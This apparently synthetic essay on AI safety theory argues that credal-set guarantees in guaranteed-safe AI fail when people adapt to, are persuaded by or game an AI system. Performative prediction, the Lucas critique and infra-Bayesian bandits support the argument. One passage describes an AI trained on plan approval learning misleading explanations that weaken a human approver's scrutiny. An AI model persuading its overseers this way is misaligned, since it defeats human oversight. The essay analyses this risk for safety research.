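# Humans who react to an AI system as a problem for fixed credal-set bounds

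## Sets of probabilities as bounds on human behaviour

A mathematical proof that an AI system is safe needs some description of how the people around the system behave, because the risk depends on what they do. For example, a driver may or may not brake for an automated car, and a patient may or may not follow automated advice. One line of AI safety research uses a set of probability distributions over what people might do, instead of predicting what they will do. Researchers then try to prove that the system keeps the risk of harm below an agreed level for every distribution in the set, which serves as a bound on human behaviour. But people change their behaviour in response to AI systems, so a bound that was right before a system came into use may be wrong afterwards. The mathematics of such bounds is older than AI safety and comes from philosophy, statistics and economics.

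### Credal sets and Knightian uncertainty

Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, starts from two urns filled with black and white balls. Half the balls in the first urn are black, so the probability of drawing black from it is 0.5. Nobody knows anything about the mixture in the second urn, so the evidence supports no single probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in 1921.

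A credal set, which represents that condition, is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, all of which the modeller treats as possible. "Convex" means that every weighted average of two distributions in the set is also in the set. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) likens such a set to a committee in which each member holds one probability function. The members carry no weights, because a modeller who weighted them could average them into a single distribution, which would remove the Knightian part of the uncertainty.

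Each distribution in the set gives an expected value for any quantity. The lower expectation is the smallest of these values, and the upper expectation is the largest. Suppose, as Hill does, that the probability of black in the unknown urn lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is black then has a lower expectation of 0.3 and an upper expectation of 0.7, and so does the same bet on white. Either bet on the known urn has an expectation of exactly 0.5. Someone who judges bets by their lower expectation will prefer the known urn whichever colour the bet is on, and many people choose this way. No single probability can reproduce this pattern, because black and white in the unknown urn would each need a probability below 0.5, but the two must add up to 1.

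The philosopher Isaac Levi defended sets of probabilities from 1974 onwards and called them credal sets. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, he held that on some evidence a determinate number "would be unwarranted and arbitrary". He wanted the sets convex because he saw every average of two conflicting distributions as a possible way to settle the conflict. That argument is not very clear, and a pair of events that is independent under both distributions can become dependent under their average. Averaging doesn't change the worst case for a single expected value, since the minimum always occurs at a corner of the set (in the urn example, at 0.3 or 0.7).

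Peter Walley built a full theory of statistics on this idea in his 1991 book. He interpreted a lower expectation as the highest price a person would pay for a gamble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* gives the theorem that a person's buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower expectations of some set of probabilities. In economics, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 the rule of choosing the act with the highest worst-case expected utility over such a set.

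The usual objection to that rule is that it is too cautious. If the probability of black in the unknown urn may be anything from 0 to 1, the rule ranks a bet on that urn below a bet on an urn with one black ball in a hundred. A defender can use a narrower set, but as Hill points out, it is then hard to tell whether that set reflects better information or just more tolerance for uncertainty. The same problem arises in safety, where data alone do not determine how wide a set of possible human behaviours should be, so whoever chooses the set is also deciding how cautious to be.

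### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, brought sets of this kind into a general proposal for AI safety. They argue that current testing can reveal faults but cannot reliably bound their probability. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. They want advanced AI systems to come with quantitative guarantees like those regulators expect for aircraft or nuclear plants, and they build the guarantee from three components.

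The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model and issues a certificate that others can audit. For an automated car, the world model would include the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users, and the specification would include traffic rules and a requirement to avoid injury.

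In the formal version, the system follows a policy π, its rule for choosing actions. For each state of the world s and action a, the world model m returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. Credal sets are one case, mentioned in a footnote, and if each set has only one member, m is an ordinary probabilistic model. The specification assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read and check.

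The authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and interpretable, and remark that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. They instead propose using nondeterminism, as in automata theory, where a model lists alternatives without assigning them probabilities. The world model may contain a set of possible behaviours for each human, where each behaviour can itself be random. The verifier must then confirm that the specification holds for every combination of behaviours in those sets. A designer can also combine a strict model of the sensors with a much looser model of the social setting in the same system.

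A set may contain infinitely many distributions, so the verifier cannot try them one at a time. The usual method treats the problem as a game. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey models in which the probabilities of moving from state to state are known only to lie in some set. An imaginary opponent, by convention called nature, picks from the set whatever is worst for the agent. To bound the probability of harm under a policy π, one sets V(s) = 1 in every harmful state and, in the other states, repeatedly computes

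V(s) = the maximum, over all P in m(s, π(s)), of Σ P(s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Starting from zero in the harmless states, the values climb towards the highest probability of harm that nature can bring about.

The calculation is easiest when nature's choice in one state places no limit on its choice in another. This assumption is usually loose for people. A driver who is aggressive at one junction is probably aggressive at the next, but the assumption lets nature pick a different temperament each time. The resulting bound is still valid but higher than necessary, and constraints that tie the choices together can make the computation much harder. Suilen and colleagues point to the model checkers PRISM and Storm as software for the simpler cases. *Data-driven probabilistic modeling and verification of human driver behavior* is a precedent for modelling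 people this way. It describes a driver model whose transition probabilities lie in convex sets estimated from experimental data, and reports formal verification of the model's properties.

The wider proposal has some recognition in the field. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but adds that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".

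### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, turned the idea into a research programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. He wanted a guarantee that the probability of an unsafe course of events would be at most p under each of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. He contrasted this with evaluations that test a model on a finite list of questions.

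Dalrymple also asked for a modelling language that handles Bayesian uncertainty, which has probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, which has none, in one mathematical structure. He reasoned that some spaces of possibilities come with no probability measure, or even a natural meaning for "uniform". His leading candidate was convex sets of distributions. He noted that two groups had independently arrived at nearly the same construction, one of them in work on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning whose hypotheses are sets of distributions.

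That candidate has a technical flaw, because its bounds can depend on the order in which the model places two events even when neither event affects the other. Suppose one person tosses a fair coin and another, who cannot see it, calls heads or tails. Nothing is known about how the second person chooses. If the model puts the call before the toss, the call is right with probability 0.5. If it puts the toss first, the model allows the call to depend on the result, so the probability of a correct call may be anything from 0 to 1. Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, fix this by naming each unknown choice so that the model keeps track of which choices are which, and they prove that the fix gives tighter bounds. A large world model assembled from separate parts, some of them people, needs a fix of this kind.

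ARIA then dropped the programme's machine-learning phase. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities ARIA had planned to pay for would probably arrive anyway. He named a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a demonstration. Version 2.0 of the thesis followed in May 2026 under a new programme director, Nora Ammann. In *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to the mathematical tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

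Ammann still wants one framework that "hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty", and she lists imprecise probabilistic models as a step beyond ordinary probabilistic ones. However, the first applications are now in cybersecurity. Robotics in human environments remains a possible domain, but the programme ends in late 2027. The change makes sense, but it postpones the hardest test of the 2024 proposal, because a proof about a firewall can cover every possible input without needing a set of plausible human behaviours.

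### What such a guarantee asserts and assumes

If C is the credal set of human behaviour, the guarantee is that the probability of harm under the policy π is at most p for every distribution in C. The bound applies to each distribution separately rather than to an average over C, since C assigns no weights to its distributions.

The designers of an automated car might assume that when it merges into traffic, the driver behind lets it in with a probability between 0.80 and 0.95, and that a refusal leads to a collision one time in a thousand. The risk per merge then lies between 0.00005 and 0.0002, so the designers can guarantee that it is at most 0.0002. If real drivers give way 90 per cent of the time, the true risk is 0.0001 and the guarantee holds. If they give way only 60 per cent of the time, the true risk is 0.0004, twice the guaranteed maximum, even though the proof contains no error.

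The guarantee therefore holds only if actual behaviour lies in C, which the proof cannot establish. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) argues more generally that if the class of world models is wrong, a policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic in reality. Dalrymple and colleagues concede most of this. Their definition requires the world model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. They reply that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit so that a regulator can challenge them. They also suggest monitoring the running system for signs that the model is inaccurate.

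The reply is reasonable, but a set of human behaviours can be easy to inspect and still be wrong. The paper includes a simple allowance for error. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, this is about 90 per cent over a thousand steps. For a bridge or a sensor, engineers may have failure records from which to estimate ε. For a set of human behaviours, ε is the probability that people do something the designers left out. This is hard to estimate because designers use a set when they cannot assign a single reliable probability to what people will do.

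A Bayesian approach has a similar requirement. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) studies a system that assigns probabilities to many theories of the world and updates them as data arrive. The true theory must be among those the system considers, because updating can shift probability towards better theories but cannot add a missing one.

In the formal definition, the set m(s, a) can vary with the state and action, so a designer need not assume the same human behaviour whatever the system does. The suggestion for modelling people is simpler, with one set of behaviours for each person. A designer who chooses a credal set for human behaviour before deployment and keeps it the same for every policy relies on a fixed bound.

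## How people's reactions make a fixed bound fail

A fixed bound can fail just because people get to know the system. Before an automated car starts regularly passing a pedestrian crossing, for example, its designers watch the crossing and find that someone steps out in front of an approaching car with probability between 0.01 and 0.05. If someone steps out, the car hits them with probability at most 0.002. The risk per pass is therefore at most 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, so the designers guarantee no more than 1 collision in 10,000 passes.

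Everyone in the neighbourhood eventually learns that the car always yields. People stop waiting for a gap, and the probability that someone steps out rises to 0.40. The car works as well as before, but the risk of a collision on each pass can now be as high as 0.40 × 0.002 = 0.0008. The chance of at least one collision in a thousand passes was supposed to stay below 10 per cent, but it can now reach 55 per cent.

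The same thing can happen in an office. An AI system draws up plans, and a human approver has to sign each one before the system carries it out. One plan in 100 is unsafe, and in trials the approver catches at least 90 per cent of the unsafe ones, so at most 1 plan in 1,000 (0.01 × 0.10) is unsafe and gets through. Later the approver comes to trust the system, or finds its explanations persuasive, and catches only 60 per cent. Now 4 unsafe plans in every 1,000 get through instead of at most 1.

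The numbers in both examples are invented, but Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar worry. They warn that a million safe miles may stop being good evidence if human drivers get used to automated vehicles and become more aggressive around them. They present this as a weakness of testing and recommend mathematical models as a stronger method. But a model has the same weakness if its designers took the set of human behaviours from the same tests.

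### The distribution map

Research on performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that began in 2020, represents this problem with a distribution map D, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe in *Performative Prediction*. For each predictive model that someone might deploy, D gives the resulting distribution of data. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea from predictions to policies, which can change both the rewards in an environment and the probabilities of moving between its states. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a separate map for each change. If the safety specification stays the same, only the map for the transition probabilities matters. Here D(π) means the distribution of human behaviour that the policy π brings about.

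Let Risk(π, P) be the probability of harm when the system follows policy π and people behave according to P. The verifier proves that Risk(π, P) ≤ p for every P in the credal set C. The public cares about Risk(π, D(π)), where D(π) is how people behave once they have reacted to π. The proof covers this risk only if D(π) lies in C. But the designers collected their data under an earlier policy π₀ (in the crossing example, ordinary human driving), so the data support only the claim that D(π₀) lies in C. Even a very large amount of additional data from π₀ would only make the estimate of D(π₀) more precise and would leave D(π) unknown.

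Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a predictive model in a way that also works for risk:

Risk(π, D(π)) = Risk(π, D(π₀)) + [Risk(π, D(π)) − Risk(π, D(π₀))].

The first term is the risk of the new policy if people go on behaving as before, and old data can bound it. The bracket is the effect of their reaction. With the highest values in each example, the first term is 1 in 10,000 for the crossing, and the reaction adds 7 in 10,000. For the approver, the first term is 1 in 1,000, and the reaction adds 3 in 1,000.

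The original framework's world model already lets human behaviour depend on the state and on the system's action. That covers a pedestrian who steps back because the car is speeding up, but not one who steps out before the car has done anything, because she expects it to stop. Her expectation comes from the car's policy as a whole, and two cars with different policies may be doing exactly the same thing when she decides. A designer could add people's expectations to the state, but would then need a model of how those expectations form. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), a thesis on judging new policies from old data, explicitly assumes that the outcome of a given action in a given situation keeps the same distribution after the new policy goes into use.

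Even a safety correction can break that assumption. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) examines a procedure in which engineers run a vehicle without a safety margin, record how far other road users stray from their predicted paths, and calculate a margin from those errors. The margin changes how the vehicle moves, the other road users react to the change, and the recorded errors no longer describe their behaviour. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car. The pedestrian's behaviour is poor evidence about what pedestrians do when the car accelerates. The usual theorems on learning from data don't help much here because, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out, they assume that the distribution stays the same or that its shift is bounded. When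 the shift is a response to the policy, its size depends on the policy, and stronger policies may cause larger shifts.

### Which policies the set has to cover

Designers can keep the guarantee sound by making C large enough to contain D(π) for every policy they might deploy. At the crossing, the set would run from 0.01 to 0.40 and the guarantee would be 8 in 10,000. But every policy gets the same set, so a car that left pedestrians as wary as before would also get a guarantee of only 8 in 10,000, although its true risk is at most 1 in 10,000.

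If C contains only the responses to the old policy, the designers get the tighter figure, but it applies to people who still behave as they did before the car arrived. Fixed bounds usually fail this way, and the failure is easy to miss because the set fits all the available data.

A policy-indexed credal set avoids both problems in principle. It assigns each policy π its own set C(π), and the guarantee for π holds if D(π) lies in C(π). The set could run from 0.01 to 0.05 for a car that drives like a human and from 0.01 to 0.40 for one that always yields. Optimisation researchers already use such sets. *Decision-Dependent Stochastic Optimization* (2025) mentions two-stage problems in which the first decision changes what is uncertain in the second stage, so the ambiguity set depends on that decision.

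One way to build C(π) is to assume a limit on how fast behaviour can change as the policy changes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define the sensitivity of D as a number L such that the distance between D(π) and D(π′) is at most L times the distance between π and π′. They measure the first distance by how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. For a yes-or-no event, this is the difference between the two probabilities, so a rise from 0.05 to 0.40 is a distance of 0.35. If designers knew L, they could let C(π) contain every distribution whose distance from the behaviour observed under π₀ is at most L times the distance between π₀ and π. The set would be small for policies close to the tested one and larger for policies further away.

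But the value of L has to be found somehow. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, that real deployments reveal the distribution map only for the models that were deployed. They know of no published work that has collected a map this way. Researchers instead use synthetic maps or add an invented reaction to real data.

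Testing the final policy itself helps only partly, because people may take a long time to adjust to it. The map D describes behaviour after people have finished reacting, but not how long that takes. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that traffic may settle within hours of a change in route recommendations, while loan applicants may need years to work out how a bank's model treats them. Suppose the step-out probability at the crossing starts at 0.03 and each month moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.40. It is about 0.07 after one month, just over 0.10 after two and about 0.30 after a year. If designers ran a one-month trial and then raised the upper limit to 0.10 for safety, the limit would be wrong again a month later. A guarantee for the whole period needs a set that contains the behaviour at every stage of the change, including the end.

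A trial can also mislead because its participants differ from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a company that tests a route-planning app on users in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test users behave in ways that confirm the app's predictions, while the wider population behaves in ways that refute them. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the resulting error, but these limits weaken as the system changes people's behaviour more.

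### Adaptation, persuasion and gaming

Reflexivity means that people's behaviour depends on the system or prediction meant to describe it. Emile Grunberg, an economist who had worked on the subject since the 1950s, complained in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that writers used "reflexive prediction" for distinct phenomena. For safety bounds, it helps to separate reactions by what causes them.

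People can adapt to a system through experience with it, without trying to defeat it. The pedestrians have learned that the car yields, and an approver who has seen 500 good plans in a row may read the next one less carefully.

Persuasion happens when the system's outputs change what people believe or want. For example, an explanation may make an unsafe plan look safe to the approver. This can happen without anyone intending it. If developers train a system on whether its plans are approved, training will favour explanations that get plans approved, including some that are wrong.

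In gaming, people work out the system's rule and change their behaviour to get the result they want. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the standard model. A person with original characteristics x₀ chooses the new characteristics x that maximise u(x, π) − c(x, x₀), where u is the benefit of presenting x to a system with policy π and c is the cost of changing. A loan applicant might alter her payment pattern because the bank's model rewards it. At the crossing, someone might step out just to hold up the car, which now carries little risk because the car always stops.

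Designers need to measure different things for each of these causes. They can partly estimate how far gaming will go from what people stand to gain or lose by it, and they can record adaptation in a long enough trial. Persuasion is harder to bound from past data, because the reaction depends on what the system will say, and a more capable system may find arguments that no approver has met before. In practice the causes mix, and a fall in the approver's catch rate from 90 to 60 per cent looks the same in the records whether it came from well-earned trust or from misleading explanations.

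A bound can also fail because of a modelling error. If pedestrians had stepped out with a probability of 0.07 all along, then D(π₀) was never in C, and observing the crossing for longer would have shown this. Behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the system, for instance because a school opens next to the crossing. Distinguishing such a change from a reaction requires estimating what people would have done over the same period under the old policy. A similar crossing that the car never passes gives some idea, as long as people don't carry their new habits from one crossing to the other.

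The repair also depends on why the bound failed. More data from the same policy will correct a modelling error. If a school has opened, the designers can update the set, and the update won't cause a second school to open. But when people are reacting to the car, an update that leads to a new policy gives them something new to react to. Methods that recalculate the bound have to address whether this cycle of updates and reactions settles down.

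### Why an allowance for model error does not help

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step, but this allowance covers people's reactions only if ε is a valid limit for the policy that is running. If it is, the model is right at all n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. It is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, and if it has been right so far, it is right at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε, so the probabilities multiply. The errors don't have to be independent.

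If people react, ε depends on the policy and should be written ε(π). Suppose the designers estimated the earlier ε of 1 in 10,000 under π₀. If the true value for the new policy is 1 in 1,000, the formula gives 37 per cent over a thousand steps instead of 90 per cent. If it is 1 in 100, the formula gives about 4 in 100,000.

A lasting reaction is worse still, because the formula suits a model that is usually right and occasionally wrong. Once pedestrians have learned that the car yields, the probability that someone steps out is 0.40 at every pass. The set from 0.01 to 0.05 is then wrong at every pass, so ε(π) is 1 and the formula guarantees success with probability at least 0. This is true but uninformative, since the car still completes at least 9,992 passes in 10,000 without a collision. Using the old ε would give a high guarantee, but an unsupported one.

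The designers could instead use the largest ε(π) among all the policies they might deploy. The formula would be valid again, but they would need to know how wrong the model is for policies that nobody has tried. Searching for a good policy makes this problem worse, since a search that scores thousands of policies against the model will tend to favour those that look good *because* the model is wrong about them. The winner therefore probably has a higher ε than a typical policy.

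Dalrymple and colleagues do not commit to a fixed bound. Their definition of the world model already includes people's reactions, which are among the system's relevant effects. They also note in a footnote that powerful AI will probably create new situations by itself, so one should assume a distribution shift. The problem is with the simpler suggestion of giving each person one set of behaviours, if designers fill that set from observations made before deployment.

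### Public predictions and the Lucas critique

Economists faced the same difficulty long before AI systems existed. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, gave a partial answer, as did Herbert Simon the same year. They distinguished private predictions from public ones, which people can act on, and proved that a public prediction can still come true.

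Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of the proof. Let ŷ be the published prediction, a number between 0 and 1, and let R(ŷ) be the outcome after people have heard it. The prediction is correct if R(ŷ) = ŷ. At ŷ = 0 the outcome cannot be below the prediction, and at ŷ = 1 it cannot be above it, so if R is continuous, the two must be equal at some value of ŷ from 0 to 1. Suppose a sign at the crossing displays the expected share of passes at which someone steps out, and people become more careful when the number is high, so that R(ŷ) = 0.40 − 0.6ŷ. If the sign showed 0.40, the share would be only 0.16 and the prediction would be wrong, but 0.25 would be correct because R(0.25) = 0.25.

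The theorem is less useful than it sounds. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) notes that the forecaster must know R, including how far people believe the forecast, so a correct prediction may exist but the forecaster may never find it. His model relaxes this requirement for groups in which enough people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when they avoid a predicted jam. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that even in a well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

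Continuity is also a real restriction. School counsellors may give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, so a tiny change in a prediction near the cut-off can make a large difference to the student. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives an example in which the probability of an event is ŷ + 0.01 if the prediction ŷ is at most 0.5, and ŷ − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single prediction is correct. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it will be right on average, and Perdomo proves that forecasters can find such randomised predictions efficiently without assuming continuity, provided that predictions affect only the outcomes. But the randomised forecast in this example gives almost no information about which outcome will occur. Forecasting 0 would make the event's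 probability 0.01 and forecasting 1 would make it 0.99, so either forecast would have a much smaller error.

A safety guarantee requires an acceptably low risk as well as a correct prediction. If designers correctly predict that people will step out at 40 per cent of passes, the car's risk is still up to 8 in 10,000.

The Lucas critique is closer to the case of an AI policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) objected to how governments used statistical models of the economy. Economists estimated the models' parameters from past data and then simulated new policies with the parameters held fixed. But the parameters summarised decisions by households and firms, which depended on what they expected the government to do. Lucas therefore replaced the fixed parameters θ with a function θ(λ), where λ describes the policy. He stressed that his complaint was not about estimation error.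 In the notation used here, even a perfect estimate of how the economy worked before the change would be an estimate of D(π₀), while evaluating the new policy requires D(π).

Lucas's best-known example concerns inflation. Suppose firms produce more only when prices rise faster than they expected, and output rises by half a percentage point for each point of unexpected inflation. While people expect 2 per cent, a year of 4 per cent inflation goes with 1 per cent more output, and there is what looks like a reliable trade-off in the data. A government that acts on it and holds inflation at 4 per cent gets the extra output only until people expect 4 per cent. Lucas also calculated that if firms expected an investment tax credit to come and go, in force for one year on average and then absent for five, its effect on investment could be around 4.5 times the standard estimate. He thought a better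 treatment of delays would lower the figure somewhat but leave it far too large to ignore.

Lucas's argument carries over directly to world models. He accepted that the economic models forecast well in the short run, but denied that this was evidence about what a new policy would do. Similarly, a model that predicts pedestrians accurately in today's traffic may predict them poorly in traffic full of cars that always yield. Lucas assumed that people make optimal decisions, which pedestrians don't always do, but they only need to respond somehow for a fixed bound to fail. He also argued that responses become more predictable when the policy is a stable rule that people understand, so policy makers who want to forecast what citizens will do "must take the latter into their confidence". An AI developer who replaces the policy every few weeks gives people little chance to form settled expectations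 and researchers little chance to measure them.

### Self-consistent sets

Just as a prediction can remain correct after it is published, a credal set can remain correct after people react to the policy planned against it. Suppose designers choose a set C and plan a policy π_C that meets the safety specification for every distribution in C. Let D(π_C) be the distribution of people's behaviour once they have finished reacting to π_C. The set is self-consistent if it contains D(π_C), and the safety guarantee then holds for that behaviour.

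Suppose the designers at the crossing may not exceed a risk of 1 in 10,000, and they can slow the car down to make a collision less likely when someone steps out. If the set of probabilities that someone steps out runs from 0.01 to 0.05, a collision probability of 0.002 is low enough. But people react to the car, the probability of stepping out rises to 0.40, and the set is not self-consistent. The designers extend the set to 0.40 and must cut the collision probability to 0.00025. The slower car is even easier to walk in front of, so people now step out with a probability of 0.50, and the risk is 1.25 in 10,000, which is above the limit. If the designers extend the set to 0.60, they must cut the collision probability to about 0.00017. People step out in front of this even slower car with a probability of 0.55, which is inside the set, so the guarantee holds. To achieve this, the designers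 have had to make the car twelve times less likely to hit someone who steps out than in the original design.

A set has an advantage over a single prediction here because it only has to contain people's behaviour, not match it exactly. The set of all possible distributions is always self-consistent, whether or not people react continuously, provided that some policy is safe against it. It is therefore easy to show that a self-consistent set exists, but the only policy that is safe against every possible behaviour may be not to drive the car at all.

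Finding a small set is much harder. Designers cannot simply reuse the 1954 proof, because a verifier either passes a policy or rejects it, and a slight change in C can make designers switch to a very different policy. It helps that self-consistency depends only on the reaction to π_C and not on the whole distribution map. Kehrenberg and colleagues make the same point about stable predictive models, whose stability one can check using only the data they bring about. For a safety guarantee, however, the direct way to check is to deploy π_C and watch what people do, and nobody knows whether the guarantee holds until people have finished reacting.

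There may also be more than one self-consistent set, and a smaller one isn't always better for the people whose behavior it describes. If the car yielded only when it had to, pedestrians might stay wary and the original range of 0.01 to 0.05 could be self-consistent, but the guarantee would be tight because people were afraid of the car.

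## Infra-Bayesian worst-case planning against people's responses

Designers who don't know how people will react to a policy could let the AI system learn the range of possible reactions to each of its actions. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to do this. Its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, and its agents judge each choice by the worst case in the set. Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy introduced the theory in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* to solve a problem that arises when a learner interacts with other learners, as an AI system does with people.

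### The grain of truth problem

A Bayesian learner has a "grain of truth" if it gives the true description of the world a probability above zero. Its predictions then eventually become accurate. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) shows what can happen without a grain of truth. A learner assumes that a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, but the coin shows one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After 31 flips the learner has seen 21 heads and puts the probability of another head at 22/33, or two thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails. By the end of that run the learner expects tails, but the next 64 flips are heads. More data doesn't help, because no fixed bias fits the pattern.

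A grain of truth is harder to get when the environment contains other learners. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. If Alice uses a strategy that does well against everything in the class, that strategy may itself fall outside the class, which would make Bob's assumption about her false. The grain of truth problem, which remains open, is to find a natural and general class that contains its own successful learners.

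Kosoy gave a reason for the difficulty in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent itself. A powerful agent can include a weaker one among its hypotheses, but two agents usually can't include each other. A mathematical device called a reflective oracle lets them do so, but the agents must agree beforehand on which oracle and what type of prior to use, which people and AI systems could hardly do.

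A commenter on Gelb's essay objected that a learner doesn't always have to simulate what it is learning about. For example, two functions of a network may both be too hard to compute in general but give obviously different answers for one simple network, so the learner can tell them apart with a single test. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody is likely to write down a list of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the real world and is still feasible to learn.

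Infra-Bayesian hypotheses describe only part of the world. In Kosoy's example, the world is an endless sequence of bits, and a hypothesis might fix every second bit at zero and leave the others open. Its credal set then contains every probability distribution under which those fixed bits are always zero. Similarly, a hypothesis about patients could put bounds on how often they take their medicine after a reminder without describing what they are thinking.

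### The robust bandit game

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) introduced a version with credal sets, which Kosoy and Appel later renamed robust bandits. Before play begins, an imaginary adversary picks a hypothesis h\* from a class H. The learner knows H but not h\*. Each round has four steps.

1. The learner chooses an action x.
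2. The adversary chooses any distribution P in the credal set h\*(x).
3. Chance produces an outcome y according to P, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y), which is a known function of the action and the outcome.

The worst-case value of an action is its lower expectation:

v(x) = the minimum, over all P in h\*(x), of the expected value of r(x, y).

Let V\* be the largest v(x) that any action offers. This is the most that someone who knew h\* could guarantee in each round. The learner's regret after T rounds is

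R(T) = T · V\* − the learner's expected total reward.

Suppose a system reminds patients to take a daily medicine, and the reward is 1 if the patient takes it and 0 otherwise. The system can send a text message or start a conversation. After a text, patients take the medicine with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. After a conversation, the probability is between 0.3 and 0.9, because some patients enjoy the conversations and others come to resent them. The midpoints are 0.55 for the text and 0.6 for the conversation, so a system that plans for the midpoint will start conversations. The worst cases are 0.5 and 0.3, so an infra-Bayesian system that knows these ranges will send texts.

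Here V\* is 0.5. If a system always sends texts, the expected number of doses taken over 1,000 days is at least 500, so its regret is at most zero. A system that always starts conversations has a regret of 200 if patients take their doses at a rate of 0.3. If the rate is 0.9, its regret is −400 because it exceeds the guarantee. The adversary represents caution about what the learner can't predict, and the theory doesn't assume that patients are hostile.

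### Reactions inside the set

The hypothesis h\* is a policy-indexed credal set, because an action in the game can be a whole policy. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) treats an entire episode as one round, where the action is the episode's policy and the outcome is everything that happens in the episode. At the crossing, h\* would give each driving style its own range. The designers don't need to know these ranges in advance, as long as H contains a hypothesis whose sets are correct.

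Within the set, people may change their behaviour from round to round, for any motive and in response to everything the system has done so far. Appel and Kosoy's examples include a household robot whose earlier actions affect how people treat it later, and an automated portfolio that traders study to try to profit from patterns in its behaviour. The theory can thus cover adaptation, persuasion and gaming without distinguishing between them, as long as the resulting behaviour stays in h\*(x).

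Kosoy's main example is a system that sets a city's traffic lights each day. In the simplest version, the residents of one neighbourhood drive to the beach or to the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average number of trips from the neighbourhood and the average traffic on the crossing road are fixed but unknown. How residents divide their trips can depend on the weather, the films or the light settings. The system learns enough about the two averages to keep waiting times low even under the worst division of trips.

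Residents may switch destinations abruptly when a red light becomes slightly longer. A policy-indexed set built from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sensitivity limit would exclude that switch if it were too large. Kosoy requires the *sets* to vary regularly with the action, but people's choices within them can be arbitrarily irregular.

Worst-case planning uses a weaker standard of success. Researchers often compare a bandit algorithm with the best single action in hindsight, whereas Kosoy compares it with the best guaranteed value. If patients would have responded to conversations at 0.9 every day, a system that sent texts has no regret in her sense, even though its patients took at least a third fewer doses than they would have with conversations. Appel and Kosoy defend this choice for environments with states by citing a theorem that regret against the best action in hindsight can grow exponentially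 with the length of an episode, so the stricter standard may be unattainable.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

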